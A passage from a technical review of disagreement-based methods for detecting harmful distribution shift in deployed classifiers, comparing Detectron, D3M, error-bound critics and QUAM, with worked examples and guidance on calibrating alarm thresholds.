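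The argument is exact when errors and disagreements are counted, but training minimises cross-entropy, which also depends on the candidate's confidence. Suppose a two-class base model gives its own labels a probability of 99% on all 50 new inputs. A candidate that starts as a copy and lowers these probabilities to just under 50% disagrees with the base model on all 50 and reduces the weighted loss by about 3.8. Lowering the probability of the correct label on one training example from 99% to just under 50% adds only about 0.7. The candidate could therefore get five training examples wrong in this way and still have a lower total loss than when it started. The weight alone does not keep a candidate accurate, although Ginsberg and colleagues report that it needs no tuning in practice.

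Early stopping is the other safeguard. Each candidate starts as a copy of the base model and by default trains for at most ten passes through the data. Training also ends once accuracy on a held-out familiar set drops by more than five percentage points. This tolerance is looser than the limit for the well-performing set. If the base model has an error rate of 10%, the limit for that set is also 10%, but Detectron can use a candidate with an error rate of 15%.

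With enough training, a large neural network can learn to disagree with the base model on any small batch, even a familiar one. The disagreement rate then reaches 100% on both familiar and unfamiliar data, so it can't be used to tell them apart. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of similar photographs, the difference between the two disagreement rates was largest after about 50 training batches, then shrank. The suggested stopping point is when candidates disagree with the base model on about half of a familiar batch.

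One candidate may be unable to disagree with the trained model on every doubtful input, just as a single threshold can disagree on only half the gap. Detectron therefore removes the inputs on which the first candidate disagrees and trains the second to disagree only on the rest, and so on for up to five candidates. In the same pair of photograph collections, groups of up to ten candidates disagreed with the trained model on more of the shifted images than of the familiar ones at every group size, and the candidates kept their accuracy on familiar data.

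A second version of Detectron measures uncertainty as well as changed labels. For each input, it averages the class probabilities of the base model and all the candidates, then computes the entropy of the average, −Σ p̄_c ln p̄_c, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. Suppose there are two classes and one candidate, and the base model gives one class 90%. If the candidate also gives that class 90%, the entropy is about 0.33. If the candidate gives it only 55%, the entropy rises to about 0.59, even though both models still output the same label. Detectron compares the entropies of the whole batch with those from familiar data, so it can use partial disagreements that don't change the label.

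### What Detectron's theorem proves

The paper's Theorem 1 concerns a simpler test. Take a candidate that agrees with the base model on the training data but disagrees with it on some new inputs. Now draw n more inputs from P and n more from Q, none of which the candidate has trained on, and count the disagreements in each group. The theorem states that P and Q must differ if the probability of a higher count in the Q group exceeds

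p* = ½ · [1 − C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ],

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10, p* is about 0.41, and for n = 50 it is about 0.46.

Without a shift, both counts have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the higher one. The probability of a tie is at least C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ, so the probability that a given count is higher is at most half the remainder, which is p*.

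The theorem shows that the inputs have changed, but not that errors have risen. It also concerns a probability, which the tester can't determine from a single pair of counts. With ten inputs in each group and no shift, the Q group can still have the higher count up to 41% of the time. A shift can also go undetected, because it may not increase this candidate's disagreements.

Detectron does not meet the theorem's conditions. It trains candidates on the whole batch and counts disagreements on the same inputs, because splitting a batch of ten or twenty would leave too few for either purpose. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge this and use the theorem only as motivation. The practical test guards against false alarms by comparing the batch with familiar ones, on which the candidates have had the same opportunity to overfit.

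### From disagreement to an error bound

An alarm gives a yes-or-no answer, but a tester may also want to know how bad the errors could be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a rival to produce an upper limit on the error rate. They call the rival a *critic*. Its *disagreement discrepancy*, Δ(h), is the increase D_Q(h) − D_P(h), whose maximum over the well-performing set is ξ. For the true rule g, this increase equals the rise in the base model's error. So if the tester finds a critic h with Δ(h) ≥ Δ(g), then err(f; P) + Δ(h) is an upper limit on the new error rate. Allowing for finite samples, the bound is

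err(f; Q) ≤ measured error on P + measured Δ(h) + √[(n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q)],

where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of familiar and new inputs used for the measurement. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the critic's discrepancy really is at least as large as that of the true rule. With 5,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 1%, the last term adds about 5 percentage points. With only 68 new inputs, the smallest number in some of the paper's tests, it adds at least 18.

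The bound is only "almost" provable because it assumes that some critic in the class has a discrepancy at least as large as the true rule's. The true rule need not belong to the class, as it must in the proof that errors imply disagreement. In the earlier example where correct labels turn negative above 1, every threshold critic has a discrepancy of zero on the new inputs, so the bound fails completely.

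Rosenfeld and Garg give an intuitive reason to expect the condition to hold. The tester picks the critic to make the base model look as bad as possible, whereas the true rule was not chosen with that aim. A reasonably flexible critic should therefore imply a larger loss of accuracy than the real one. They also cite evidence that a linear layer on an existing network's internal features can remain accurate under large shifts. If so, some linear rule on those features is close to the true rule, and linear critics should be flexible enough.

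This reasoning is plausible but is not an independent check. The paper points out that the condition is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. The main evidence comes from shifts where the authors had labels for the new data. They tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks, using base models trained in several ways, and compared it with methods that estimate accuracy directly, including average thresholded confidence (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022).

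| Method | True error within the limit, ordinary training | True error within the limit, domain-adversarial training | Average distance from true error, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on the network's internal features | 100% | 100% | 28 points |
| Critic on the network's output scores | 98.9% | 75% | 15 points |
| Critic on output scores, without the sampling term | 75.6% | 41.7% | 8 points |
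| Average thresholded confidence | 30% | 18.3% | 7 points |

The critic's limit is rarely wrong because it is loose. It is 28 points from the true error on average, so it may not help a hospital decide whether to stop using a model. The direct estimate is much closer on average, but with ordinary training it was too optimistic in 70% of cases.

*Domain-adversarial training*, the middle column, teaches a network features that make old and new data hard to tell apart. A critic with discrepancy Δ can tell old data from new with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2 by guessing "new" wherever it disagrees with the base model. Training that makes such guesses fail also keeps the critic's discrepancy low, whether or not the base model's errors have fallen. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this weakness from their condition, an advantage over methods whose failures nobody can anticipate. But all 11 benchmarks contain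 images, so they do not show how often the condition holds for hospital records.

### Losses that find the wrong rival

The discrepancy counts changed labels, and a count does not vary smoothly with a network's weights. Gradient-based training therefore needs a smooth substitute, known as a *surrogate loss*. Detectron uses the disagreement cross-entropy. Rosenfeld and Garg use

ln(1 + exp(s_y − average score of the other classes)),

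where s_y is the critic's score for the base model's label. This falls as that score drops below the average of the others.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, from December 2025, proves that neither of these losses is *Bayes consistent* when there are more than two classes. A surrogate loss is Bayes consistent if, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, bringing the loss ever closer to its minimum always brings the critic's true discrepancy ever closer to its maximum.

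The problem arises at inputs that occur in both old and new data. Let r be the density of an input in the old data divided by its density in the new data, with equal weight on the two data sets. Contradicting the base model increases the true discrepancy wherever r < 1, because the input is then more common in the new data. The ideal critic for Detectron's loss gives the base model's label a probability of r/(r + 1) and divides the remainder evenly among the other K − 1 classes. When r is between 1/(K − 1) and 1, those classes together have a higher probability than the base model's label, but each has a lower one, so the critic agrees with the base model where it should disagree. The loss of Rosenfeld and Garg has the same defect over a smaller range, from K/(2K − 2) to 1.

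The theorem shows that if old or new data occur in the interior of that range, even a critic that minimises the surrogate perfectly falls short of the maximum discrepancy by at least a fixed amount. More data or a larger network cannot remove this shortfall.

As a replacement, the paper proposes

−ln(1 − p_y),

where p_y is the critic's probability for the base model's label. This loss penalises only that probability and does not reward an even split among the other classes. The paper states that, combined with ordinary cross-entropy on the training data, it is Bayes consistent for any number of classes.

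A small counterexample contradicts this for more than two classes. Suppose there are five classes and only two kinds of input, a and b. Kind a makes up one-third of the old data and two-thirds of the new data, and kind b makes up the rest of each. A critic that disagrees with the base model only on kind a has a discrepancy of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, the highest possible. The proposed loss reaches its minimum when the critic gives the base model's label a probability of 1/3 on kind a and 2/3 on kind b. The loss is the same however the critic divides the other 2/3 on kind a. If the four remaining classes get 1/6 each, the base model's label still has the highest probability, so the critic agrees with the base model everywhere and its discrepancy is zero. The paper's analysis assumes that a probability below one-half is enough to change the output, which is true only with two classes.

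The losses compare as follows for five classes. The true optimum is to disagree in both columns.

| Loss on new data | Ideal critic at r = 0.5 | Ideal critic at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Detectron | Agrees | Agrees |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Proposed loss, remainder split evenly | Agrees | Agrees |
| Proposed loss, remainder on one class | Disagrees | Disagrees |

The proposed loss still improves on Detectron's because it allows the right answer, though it doesn't guarantee it. Detectron's loss forces the even split, which leads to the wrong answer.

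When the paper repeated the image experiments of Rosenfeld and Garg on 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. In a harder test, an attacker altered some of the new images to widen the difference between the bound and the true error. The new loss beat both older losses in every case when half the images were altered, and in 87.5% of cases when none were. The true maximum is unknown in all these tests, so even the best critic may have missed stronger disagreement. In the replication, the error bound failed more often than δ allowed when δ was small, whichever loss was used to train the critic.

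The new loss also improved Detectron on a heart-disease data set with five levels of severity. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a shifted batch gets a higher score than a familiar one, rose from 0.82 to 0.91 for batches of 10 patients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for batches of 20. With batches of 50, both versions were nearly perfect. The choice of loss makes no difference in tasks with two classes, such as predicting whether a patient will die, because all three losses then reduce to flipping the label.

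### What each search needs after release

Every method here trains a new model for each batch, which requires familiar data as well as the new inputs. Without the familiar data, a candidate could disagree with the model being tested on every input.

| Method | Familiar data needed after release | Training for each new batch |
|---|---|---|
| Rejectron | All n training inputs, with the base model's outputs | At most about 1/τ exact searches, each on up to n² + 2n examples |
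| Detectron | Labelled training and validation sets | Up to five candidates, by default with at most ten passes each through the training data and the batch |
| Rosenfeld and Garg's critic | Familiar inputs or their stored features, with the base model's outputs | One linear layer, from several starting points |

The critic needs the least computation of the three because its underlying network stays fixed, so the tester can compute the features of the familiar data once and then train only the last layer. Detectron adjusts whole models, and its comparison with familiar data takes a further 100 rounds of up to five candidates each, although the tester can complete those before release. A hospital that used Detectron to check a new batch every day would train up to 1,825 candidates a year and would have to keep its labelled patient records available to the monitor.

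This kind of search is impossible with some newer models. A *prior-data fitted network*, or PFN, is a pretrained network that reads a table of labelled examples together with the new cases and predicts labels for the new cases in one pass, without separate training for the task. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) points out that existing disagreement-based monitors, including D3M, assume a fixed, fully trained classifier whose weights the tester can alter. That assumption rules out using them on a PFN, because training a second copy is not an option.

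## Sampling candidate models from a posterior

D3M, by Nguyen and colleagues, does its heaviest computation before release, when it trains the base model together with a distribution of plausible alternatives. For each new batch, the monitor draws thousands of alternatives from this distribution and records the highest rate of disagreement with the base model. Unlike Detectron's searches, this requires no gradient steps or training data.

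Sampling can replace optimisation because a posterior gives much more weight to accurate models. Suppose two models have equal prior weight and, on a task with two classes, always give their own output a probability of 90%. Of 1,000 training examples, one model gets 50 wrong and the other gets 100 wrong. The training labels are then (0.9/0.1)⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times more probable under the more accurate model, so its posterior weight is larger by the same factor. Inaccurate models can make up a noticeable share of the posterior only if they vastly outnumber the accurate ones.

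Most draws from a good posterior should therefore lie in H_p or just outside it. Some will fall outside because the limit for H_p is the error of the base model, which is the average of all draws, and a typical single draw fits the data slightly worse than that average.

### How D3M builds its posterior

In a neural network classifier, the *feature extractor* turns an input into a list of numbers, φ, called features. The last layer multiplies these features by weights to get one score per class, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. D3M keeps an ordinary feature extractor but replaces the last layer with a *variational Bayesian last layer* (VBLL), a design from *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024).

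A VBLL has a Gaussian distribution over weights where an ordinary layer has fixed weights. If the weights for class k have mean w̄_k and covariance S_k, the logit for an input with features φ is also Gaussian, with

mean w̄_k · φ and variance φᵀS_kφ + σ_k²,

where σ_k² is a noise term. Training shrinks the variance along combinations of features that are common in the training data. Combinations that hardly occur there keep a variance close to the prior's, so an unusual patient can have much less certain logits than a typical one.

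Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a softmax classifier, so training fits the Gaussian as an approximation. D3M's objective for one training example, which training maximises, is

E[ln p(correct label)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is the average log-probability of the correct label over draws from the fitted distribution, q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the prior. Harrison and colleagues avoid sampling during training by replacing the first term with a lower bound that has an exact formula:

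w̄_y · φ − ln Σ_k exp[w̄_k · φ + ½(φᵀS_kφ + σ_k²)],

where y is the correct class. With diagonal covariances, training then costs about as much as it does for an ordinary last layer.

The D3M paper writes the second term as a penalty on each input's logits. Harrison and colleagues, whose code D3M uses, instead penalise the weights and divide the penalty by the number of training examples, n. Their penalty shrinks as n grows, so the posterior narrows, whereas a fixed penalty on every input's logits would keep it wide.

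Nguyen and colleagues also strengthen the penalty, multiplying the usual 1/n by 10 for the CIFAR-10 photographs and by 100 for their other data sets. For the last layer, a factor of 100 has the same effect as counting each training example as a hundredth of an example, so 10,000 examples give a posterior about as wide as 100 normally would. This makes the draws more varied, but it also adds some models that the full training set would have ruled out.

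### From draws to a maximum disagreement rate

Once training is complete, D3M handles each batch as follows:

1. Run every input through the network once to get the mean and variance of its logits.
2. Draw K sets of logits for each input, convert each set into probabilities and average them. The class with the highest average probability is the base model's output.
3. Draw K more sets of logits for each input. Divide them by a temperature τ and convert them into probabilities.
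4. Pick a label at random according to each of these sets of probabilities.
5. For each draw k from 1 to K, calculate the share of inputs on which its label differs from the base model's output.
6. Record the highest of these K disagreement rates.

The experiments use K = 5,000. For 100 patients and two classes, the two rounds of drawing produce two million random numbers, which takes little computation. D3M repeats the procedure on 1,000 familiar batches to obtain the calibration distribution.

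With batches of 100, Detectron's calibration took at least 15 times as many arithmetic operations as D3M's on CIFAR-10 and on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node images from several hospitals. On a small set of heart-disease records, it took about twice as many. These counts exclude D3M's search for good settings before release. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings and that this search adds to the computation it needs.

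The new layer barely affects accuracy. In the ablation experiments, the base model with a VBLL was correct on 76% of familiar heart-disease records, 70% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 94% of lymph-node images, compared with 77%, 72% and 94% for the same networks with an ordinary last layer. An organisation with an existing model can freeze the model's features and train only a new last layer. Harrison and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a stronger network and got 96.4% accuracy, the same as when they trained the whole network with the VBLL.

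### What random draws miss

When new inputs fill the gap in the threshold example, a random candidate's disagreement rate is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.5, and the highest rate among K candidates averages

0.5 · K/(K + 1).

With 5,000 draws, that is 99.98% of the true maximum.

More generally, suppose that the models a tester needs to find have a total posterior weight of p. The probability that K draws miss all of them is (1 − p)^K. To find at least one with 95% probability, the tester needs K = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p.

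| Posterior weight of the group | Draws needed for a 95% chance of finding it | Chance that 5,000 draws find it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99% |
| 0.0006 | about 5,000 | 95% |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | 39% |

Groups much rarer than 0.0006 will usually escape 5,000 draws, even if every model in them fits the training data perfectly.

Rare groups matter more as models get more complex. Suppose the training data leave ten gaps, each with its own threshold, and the new inputs are spread evenly over all ten. The maximum disagreement rate is still 0.5, but a candidate reaches it only if all ten thresholds lie at the ends of their gaps. An optimiser can move the thresholds there one at a time, while a random draw has to place all ten there at once.

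| Number of gaps | Largest possible disagreement | Average rate of one draw | Average highest rate in 5,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

With 100 gaps, the highest rate in 5,000 draws is closer to the average than to the maximum. More draws help only slowly.

### Why last-layer draws barely differ

If every draw in D3M outputs its most probable class, the maximum disagreement rate over 10,000 draws is only about 5% for both familiar and deteriorated data, so the monitor cannot tell the two apart.

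All the draws share one feature extractor, so they can differ only in how they weigh the same features. If the network maps two different patients to identical features, every draw gives them the same output. The weights also vary little between draws when many examples have contributed to them. Suppose the base model's two logits differ by 2, which gives its predicted class a probability of 88%, and each logit has a standard deviation of 0.3. About one draw in a million then reverses their order.

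D3M adds variety by picking labels at random and softening the probabilities. In the same example, a label picked at random differs from the base model's output 12% of the time, even though the order of the logits almost never changes. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and makes differences more frequent. With two classes, and ignoring the small variation in the logits, the rates are:

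| Temperature | Uncertain input (logits differ by 2) | Confident input (logits differ by 6) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.2% | 12 points |
| 2 | 27% | 5% | 22 points |
| 5 | 40% | 23% | 17 points |
| 10 | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

Some softening can separate the two kinds of input, but too much makes every label nearly random. Nguyen and colleagues tested temperatures from 1 to 20. At the high end, disagreement rose on both familiar and deteriorated data, and the difference between them shrank. On the photographs, the share of deteriorated batches that triggered an alarm fell from nearly 100% at a temperature of 2 to 34% at 10. On the lymph-node images, the difference in disagreement was largest at 2, as in the table. Nguyen and colleagues recommend temperatures from 1 to 5.

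The paper is inconsistent about false alarms. According to its main text, a high temperature can make D3M flag everything, but according to the caption to the ablation plots, the false positive rate on familiar data stays roughly stable. The caption is more plausible, because D3M recalculates its alarm threshold at each temperature.

With random labels and a suitable temperature, maximum disagreement rates rise to between 30% and 50% on familiar data and are often 5 to 10 percentage points higher on deteriorated data. The candidates become more varied but less accurate, and those that D3M selects usually fit the training data too poorly to belong to H_p.

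### What the sampled labels measure

D3M draws the logits and picks the label separately for each input. The 17th draw for one patient is therefore unrelated to the 17th draw for the next, and the 17th set of labels does not come from any single model. Two nearly identical patients can get opposite labels in the same set.

At a temperature of 1, the chance that a sampled label differs from the base model's output is 1 minus the average probability that the base model gives to that output. Since the labels are independent, the distribution of the maximum disagreement rate depends only on the base model's confidence in each input, the batch size and K. Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the heart-disease records, the photographs and the hospital data, and 2 for the lymph-node images. So in most of their experiments, D3M in effect tested whether the base model had become less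 confident.

In the threshold example, D3M's separate draws for each input lower the highest disagreement rate it finds. If the tester draws one threshold for the whole batch, the best of 5,000 draws disagrees with the base model on almost half of the inputs in the gap, whatever the batch size. If the tester draws a new threshold for each input, the highest rate is about 0.4 for a batch of 100 and 0.27 for a batch of 10,000, and it approaches the average of 0.25 as batches grow.

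Confidence can still reveal harm that the idealised test misses. In the earlier example with two groups of patients, growth in the high-risk group raised the error rate from 13% to 25%, but no model in H_p disagreed. D3M's average disagreement rate rises by the same amount if the base model estimates both groups' risks correctly, but it stays low if the base model is confidently wrong about the new patients.

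Harrison and colleagues tested how well a VBLL's highest class probability separates familiar from unfamiliar images. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, the area under the ROC curve was 0.969 for the VBLL, 0.946 for an ordinary network and 0.947 for a group of separately trained networks. When they came from CIFAR-100, which is much closer to the training data, the VBLL scored 0.900, the ordinary network 0.893 and the group 0.914. These results support using the layer's probabilities to flag unfamiliar images, but they don't show that the models sampled from it include plausible ones that disagree strongly with the trained model.

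### Putting a distribution on every weight

A fully Bayesian network has a distribution over the weights in every layer, so each draw can use different features. Nguyen and colleagues compared such a network with D3M on familiar data, and found that its draws disagreed even without random labels.

| | Fully Bayesian network | D3M |
|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum disagreement, heart-disease records | 30% | 44% |
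| Mean maximum disagreement, photographs | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy, heart-disease records | 79% | 76% |
| Accuracy, photographs | 70% | 70% |
| Time per calibration round, heart-disease records | about 17 minutes | about 1 second |

D3M's higher disagreement is not an advantage in itself, because raising the temperature could increase it further. On an artificial problem with two curved groups of points, the models drawn from the fully Bayesian network had visibly different class boundaries, while those drawn by D3M had nearly the same ones. Adding random labels to D3M's draws scattered disagreements across the plane but produced no new boundaries. The comparison does not include detection rates for the fully Bayesian network, so it is unclear whether its more realistic candidate models would improve detection.

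However, at 17 minutes a round, 1,000 calibration rounds take almost 12 days, compared with about 17 minutes in total for D3M. The reported reason is that the whole network has to run again for every draw. D3M runs the feature extractor once for each input and reuses the result.

### Other ways to obtain candidates

Several older methods produce plausible rivals without the restrictions of a VBLL.

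A *deep ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Each member is a complete model that fits the training data, so its disagreements on a batch come from one consistent rule. But each extra candidate requires another full training run. By the 3/p rule, ten random candidates have a 95% chance of including a given type of model only if that type makes up about a quarter of the posterior.

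*Dropout* switches off random parts of a network. Developers often use it during training to prevent overfitting. Leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different network on each run, and if the tester keeps the same parts switched off for the whole batch, each run also gives a consistent candidate. This takes little extra effort when the network already uses dropout, but all the variants stay close to one trained model.

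The *Laplace approximation* fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network, making it wider in directions where the training loss rises more slowly. Developers can add it to an existing model, but it too describes only the weights near one solution. In the tests by Harrison and colleagues, a last-layer version detected unfamiliar images about as well as a VBLL.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* moves through the space of weights in random steps, designed so that it visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Given enough time, it can reproduce the posterior accurately. For large networks it tends to stay in one region for too long, so it is more useful as a reference for small problems.

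Hofman, Damke and colleagues (November 2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods under common conditions. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting images very different from those in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On familiar images, where the task was to withhold the predictions most likely to be wrong, a single network was already hard to beat. The third test used the methods to choose which CIFAR-10 images to label for further training, and a VBLL came close to the ensembles with one network. They warn that rankings can change considerably between data sets.

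### Searching for models that are probable and divergent

Posterior sampling looks for probable models and finds divergent ones only by luck. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, propose a method called QUAM that looks for both properties together. For a given input x, it estimates

v = ∫ KL(p(y | x, w) ‖ p(y | x, w̃)) · p(w̃ | D) dw̃.

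Here w is the base model's weights, w̃ is a candidate's weights and D is the training data. The first factor measures how much the candidate's probabilities differ from the base model's, and the second is the candidate's posterior density. The integral is therefore the average divergence from the base model, with each candidate weighted by its plausibility.

A small group of very divergent models can dominate this average. Suppose a group with a posterior weight of 0.001 has a divergence of 5, and all other models agree with the base model. The true value of v is then 0.005. Ten random draws miss the group 99% of the time and give an estimate of zero. If one of the ten hits the group, the estimate is 0.5, which is a hundred times too high. Schweighofer and colleagues show that when the divergence is unbounded, the variance of an estimate based on posterior draws is also unbounded.

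Ordinary training makes such groups especially hard to find. Gradient descent begins with the features that predict the training labels most strongly, so separately trained networks often rely on the same ones. A model that uses other features may fit the data equally well, but repeated training rarely produces it.

QUAM therefore searches for what its authors call *adversarial models*, whose log posterior is within γ of the base model's and whose divergence from it on x is at least Λ. The search has four steps:

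1. Start from a copy of the base model.
2. Adjust the weights to minimise −KL + c · [L(w̃) − L(w) − γ], where L is the average loss on the training data and c is a penalty weight.
3. Increase c and repeat, so that a poor fit to the training data becomes more and more costly.
4. Keep the most divergent model whose training loss is within γ of the base model's.

Repeated searches tended to end at the same candidate. QUAM solves this by running one search per class, each trying to make the candidate assign the input to that class. It calculates v from the models encountered during these searches, giving more weight to those with lower training loss.

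On a small artificial problem, QUAM's estimates were closest to those from a long, accurate Markov chain run. The other methods missed uncertainty far from the boundary between the classes. Harder experiments used ImageNet-O, which contains unfamiliar objects that classifiers tend to label confidently, and ImageNet-A, which contains familiar objects that classifiers tend to get wrong. The table gives areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

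| Source of the uncertainty score | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-A | Errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's own probabilities | 0.626 | 0.792 | 0.867 |
| Markov chain sampling, last layer | 0.677 | 0.799 | 0.772 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.680 | 0.827 | 0.796 |
| Ensemble of retrained last layers | 0.562 | 0.686 | 0.657 |
| Ensemble of whole networks of different sizes | 0.709 | 0.874 | 0.780 |
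| QUAM, last layer | 0.753 | 0.872 | 0.904 |

Retraining the last layer several times gave the worst scores in every column, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models sampled by varying only the last layer hardly differ. QUAM also changed only the last layer, yet it scored best in two columns and nearly tied for best in the third. Changing the last layer can evidently produce useful rival models on these data, but random methods fail to find them.

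The right-hand column is the most relevant to monitoring because it concerns wrong outputs. In that column, every method except QUAM did worse than the base model's own probabilities. This suggests that a sampling-based monitor should have to outperform a simple confidence score to justify the extra computation.

QUAM needs the training data and a new set of searches for each input. With 1,000 classes, a full run takes 1,000 searches per input, although a tester can search only the most probable classes. QUAM did better than dropout on both ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, even when limited to the same amount of computation. All the searches for both image sets also took less computation than training one more member of an ensemble.

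QUAM's experiments score one input at a time, so the method would need changes to serve as a batch alarm. In the threshold example, it could find a disagreeing candidate for almost every input in the gap, which would give a disagreement rate near 1, as Detectron's way of counting does. To match the idealised test, QUAM would have to search for the single candidate that disagrees most over the whole batch.

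### Which method to choose

| Method | Cost of more candidates | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Variational last layer | Very low | Frequent batches, little computing power, no access to training data |
| Deep ensemble | One full training run each | A few distinct rivals are worth the expense |
| Dropout | One run of the network each | The existing model already uses dropout |
| Laplace approximation | Low after one initial calculation | An existing model that nobody wants to retrain |
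| Markov chain sampling | Very high for large networks | Small models, or checks on other methods |
| QUAM | Several searches per input, with training data | A few inputs where a mistake would be serious |

A hospital could combine these methods by running D3M every day on the ward's own computers and sending only suspicious batches to a secure research system that still holds the training data. That system could then search for rival models that the random draws missed.

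### Large models

Training an ensemble of very large networks usually takes too much compute, so the practical options mostly leave the main network unchanged. Harrison and colleagues used a language model with 175 billion parameters to turn film reviews into features, and trained only a small classifier on them. When there were few training reviews, a VBLL gave clearly better probabilities than an ordinary small network. The experiment did not measure disagreement between draws. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest running QUAM on large models through efficient fine-tuning methods, which adjust only a small number of weights.

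The Laplace approximation can be difficult to compute, even for only the last layer of a network. Schweighofer and colleagues could not compute it for their 1,000-class ImageNet models on the hardware they had. A diagonal covariance, like the one in D3M, is easier to compute because it ignores correlations between weights.

For language models, the software by Hofman and colleagues includes *semantic entropy*, which generates several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. All the answers come from one set of weights, so the method has the same limit as D3M's random labels. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a low uncertainty score, even if another model that fits the training data equally well would answer differently.

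## Setting the alarm threshold

Whichever method supplies the candidates, the tester can interpret the highest disagreement rate on a batch only by comparing it with the calibration distribution. The tester has searched thousands of candidates for the one that disagrees most, so the rate is high even when nothing has changed. On familiar heart-disease records, D3M's maximum disagreement rate averages 44%. A rate of 45% on new heart-disease patients would therefore be unremarkable, but the same rate on the lymph-node images would be far above their usual level.

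Many organisations use a fixed cut-off instead of a calibrated threshold. In financial services the most common measure is the population stability index, which compares the old and new distributions of a variable. Practitioners typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that such rules have no known error rates. Calibration sets the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate, α.

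### Reading the threshold from familiar batches

D3M sets its threshold as follows:

1. Set aside a large collection of familiar inputs that played no part in training. They need no labels.
2. Draw a batch of m inputs from it at random, with replacement, so the same input can occur twice.
3. Find the maximum disagreement rate among K draws and record it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T recorded rates.
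5. Take the (1 − α) quantile of these rates as the threshold. With T = 1,000 and α = 0.10, this is roughly the 100th highest.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how the threshold settles as T grows, using α = 0.10. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Familiar batches, T | Heart-disease records | CIFAR-10 photographs | Camelyon17 lymph-node images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.457 ± 0.011 | 0.452 ± 0.013 | 0.306 ± 0.011 |
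| 50 | 0.468 ± 0.007 | 0.464 ± 0.009 | 0.312 ± 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.467 ± 0.004 | 0.463 ± 0.008 | 0.312 ± 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.470 ± 0.000 | 0.463 ± 0.005 | 0.310 ± 0.000 |

Five batches give a threshold that is slightly too low, because so few values rarely include the upper end of the distribution. The average hardly moves after 50 batches, and the recommended minimum is roughly 50.

A small error in the threshold can cause a large error in the false positive rate. If the calibration batches are independent, a threshold set from 50 of them to give a 10% false positive rate has an actual rate between about 3% and 19% in 95% of cases. With 1,000 batches, the range narrows to between 8% and 12%. D3M's rounds are quick, so there is little reason to use only 50.

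### How much of the maximum is chance

D3M's formulas draw a label separately for each input, so we can calculate how high the maximum gets by chance. The calculation below is not in the D3M paper, but it applies the paper's formulas to a simple case in which every input has a 0.30 probability of getting a label that differs from the base model's output. This figure is realistic because the base model for CIFAR-10 is right on 70% of familiar photographs, so if its probabilities are accurate, labels drawn from them contradict it about 30% of the time.

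In a batch of 100, one draw contradicts the base model on 30 inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The highest of 5,000 such draws reaches about 47. The increase from 0.30 to 0.47 is pure chance, since no draw has a greater tendency to disagree than any other. In general, the maximum is roughly

p̄ + c · √(v/m),

where p̄ is the average probability of disagreement, v is the average of p(1 − p) over the inputs, and c depends on the number of draws. For 5,000 draws, c is about 3.7.

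The chance part shrinks as batches grow:

| Batch size, m | Average highest rate in 5,000 draws | Step between possible rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.001 |

The average maximum also grows with the number of draws, but slowly. For a batch of 100, it is 0.42 with 100 draws, 0.45 with 1,000 and 0.50 with 50,000.

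For this reason m, K and the temperature must be the same in calibration and in use. Suppose a tester calibrates with 100 draws, gets a threshold of 0.45, and then monitors with 5,000 draws to search more thoroughly. The alarm will sound on more than 99% of familiar batches. A mismatch in batch size can instead make the alarm sound too rarely. Calibrating on batches of 50 gives a threshold of 0.58. If the hospital then tests batches of 100, the average disagreement has to rise from 0.30 to about 0.40 before most batches trigger the alarm.

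The proof of D3M's false positive guarantee also assumes a mismatch between calibration, which discards candidates outside the well-performing set, and monitoring, which keeps them because there is no time to check. The practical version avoids this by keeping all candidates in both stages. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to a badly adjusted balance, because the candidates fit the training data too poorly, but to about the same extent in both stages. They add that the poor fit can spread out the calibration distribution and push the threshold towards 1, leaving little room for a harmful shift to exceed it.

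### Small batches and tied rates

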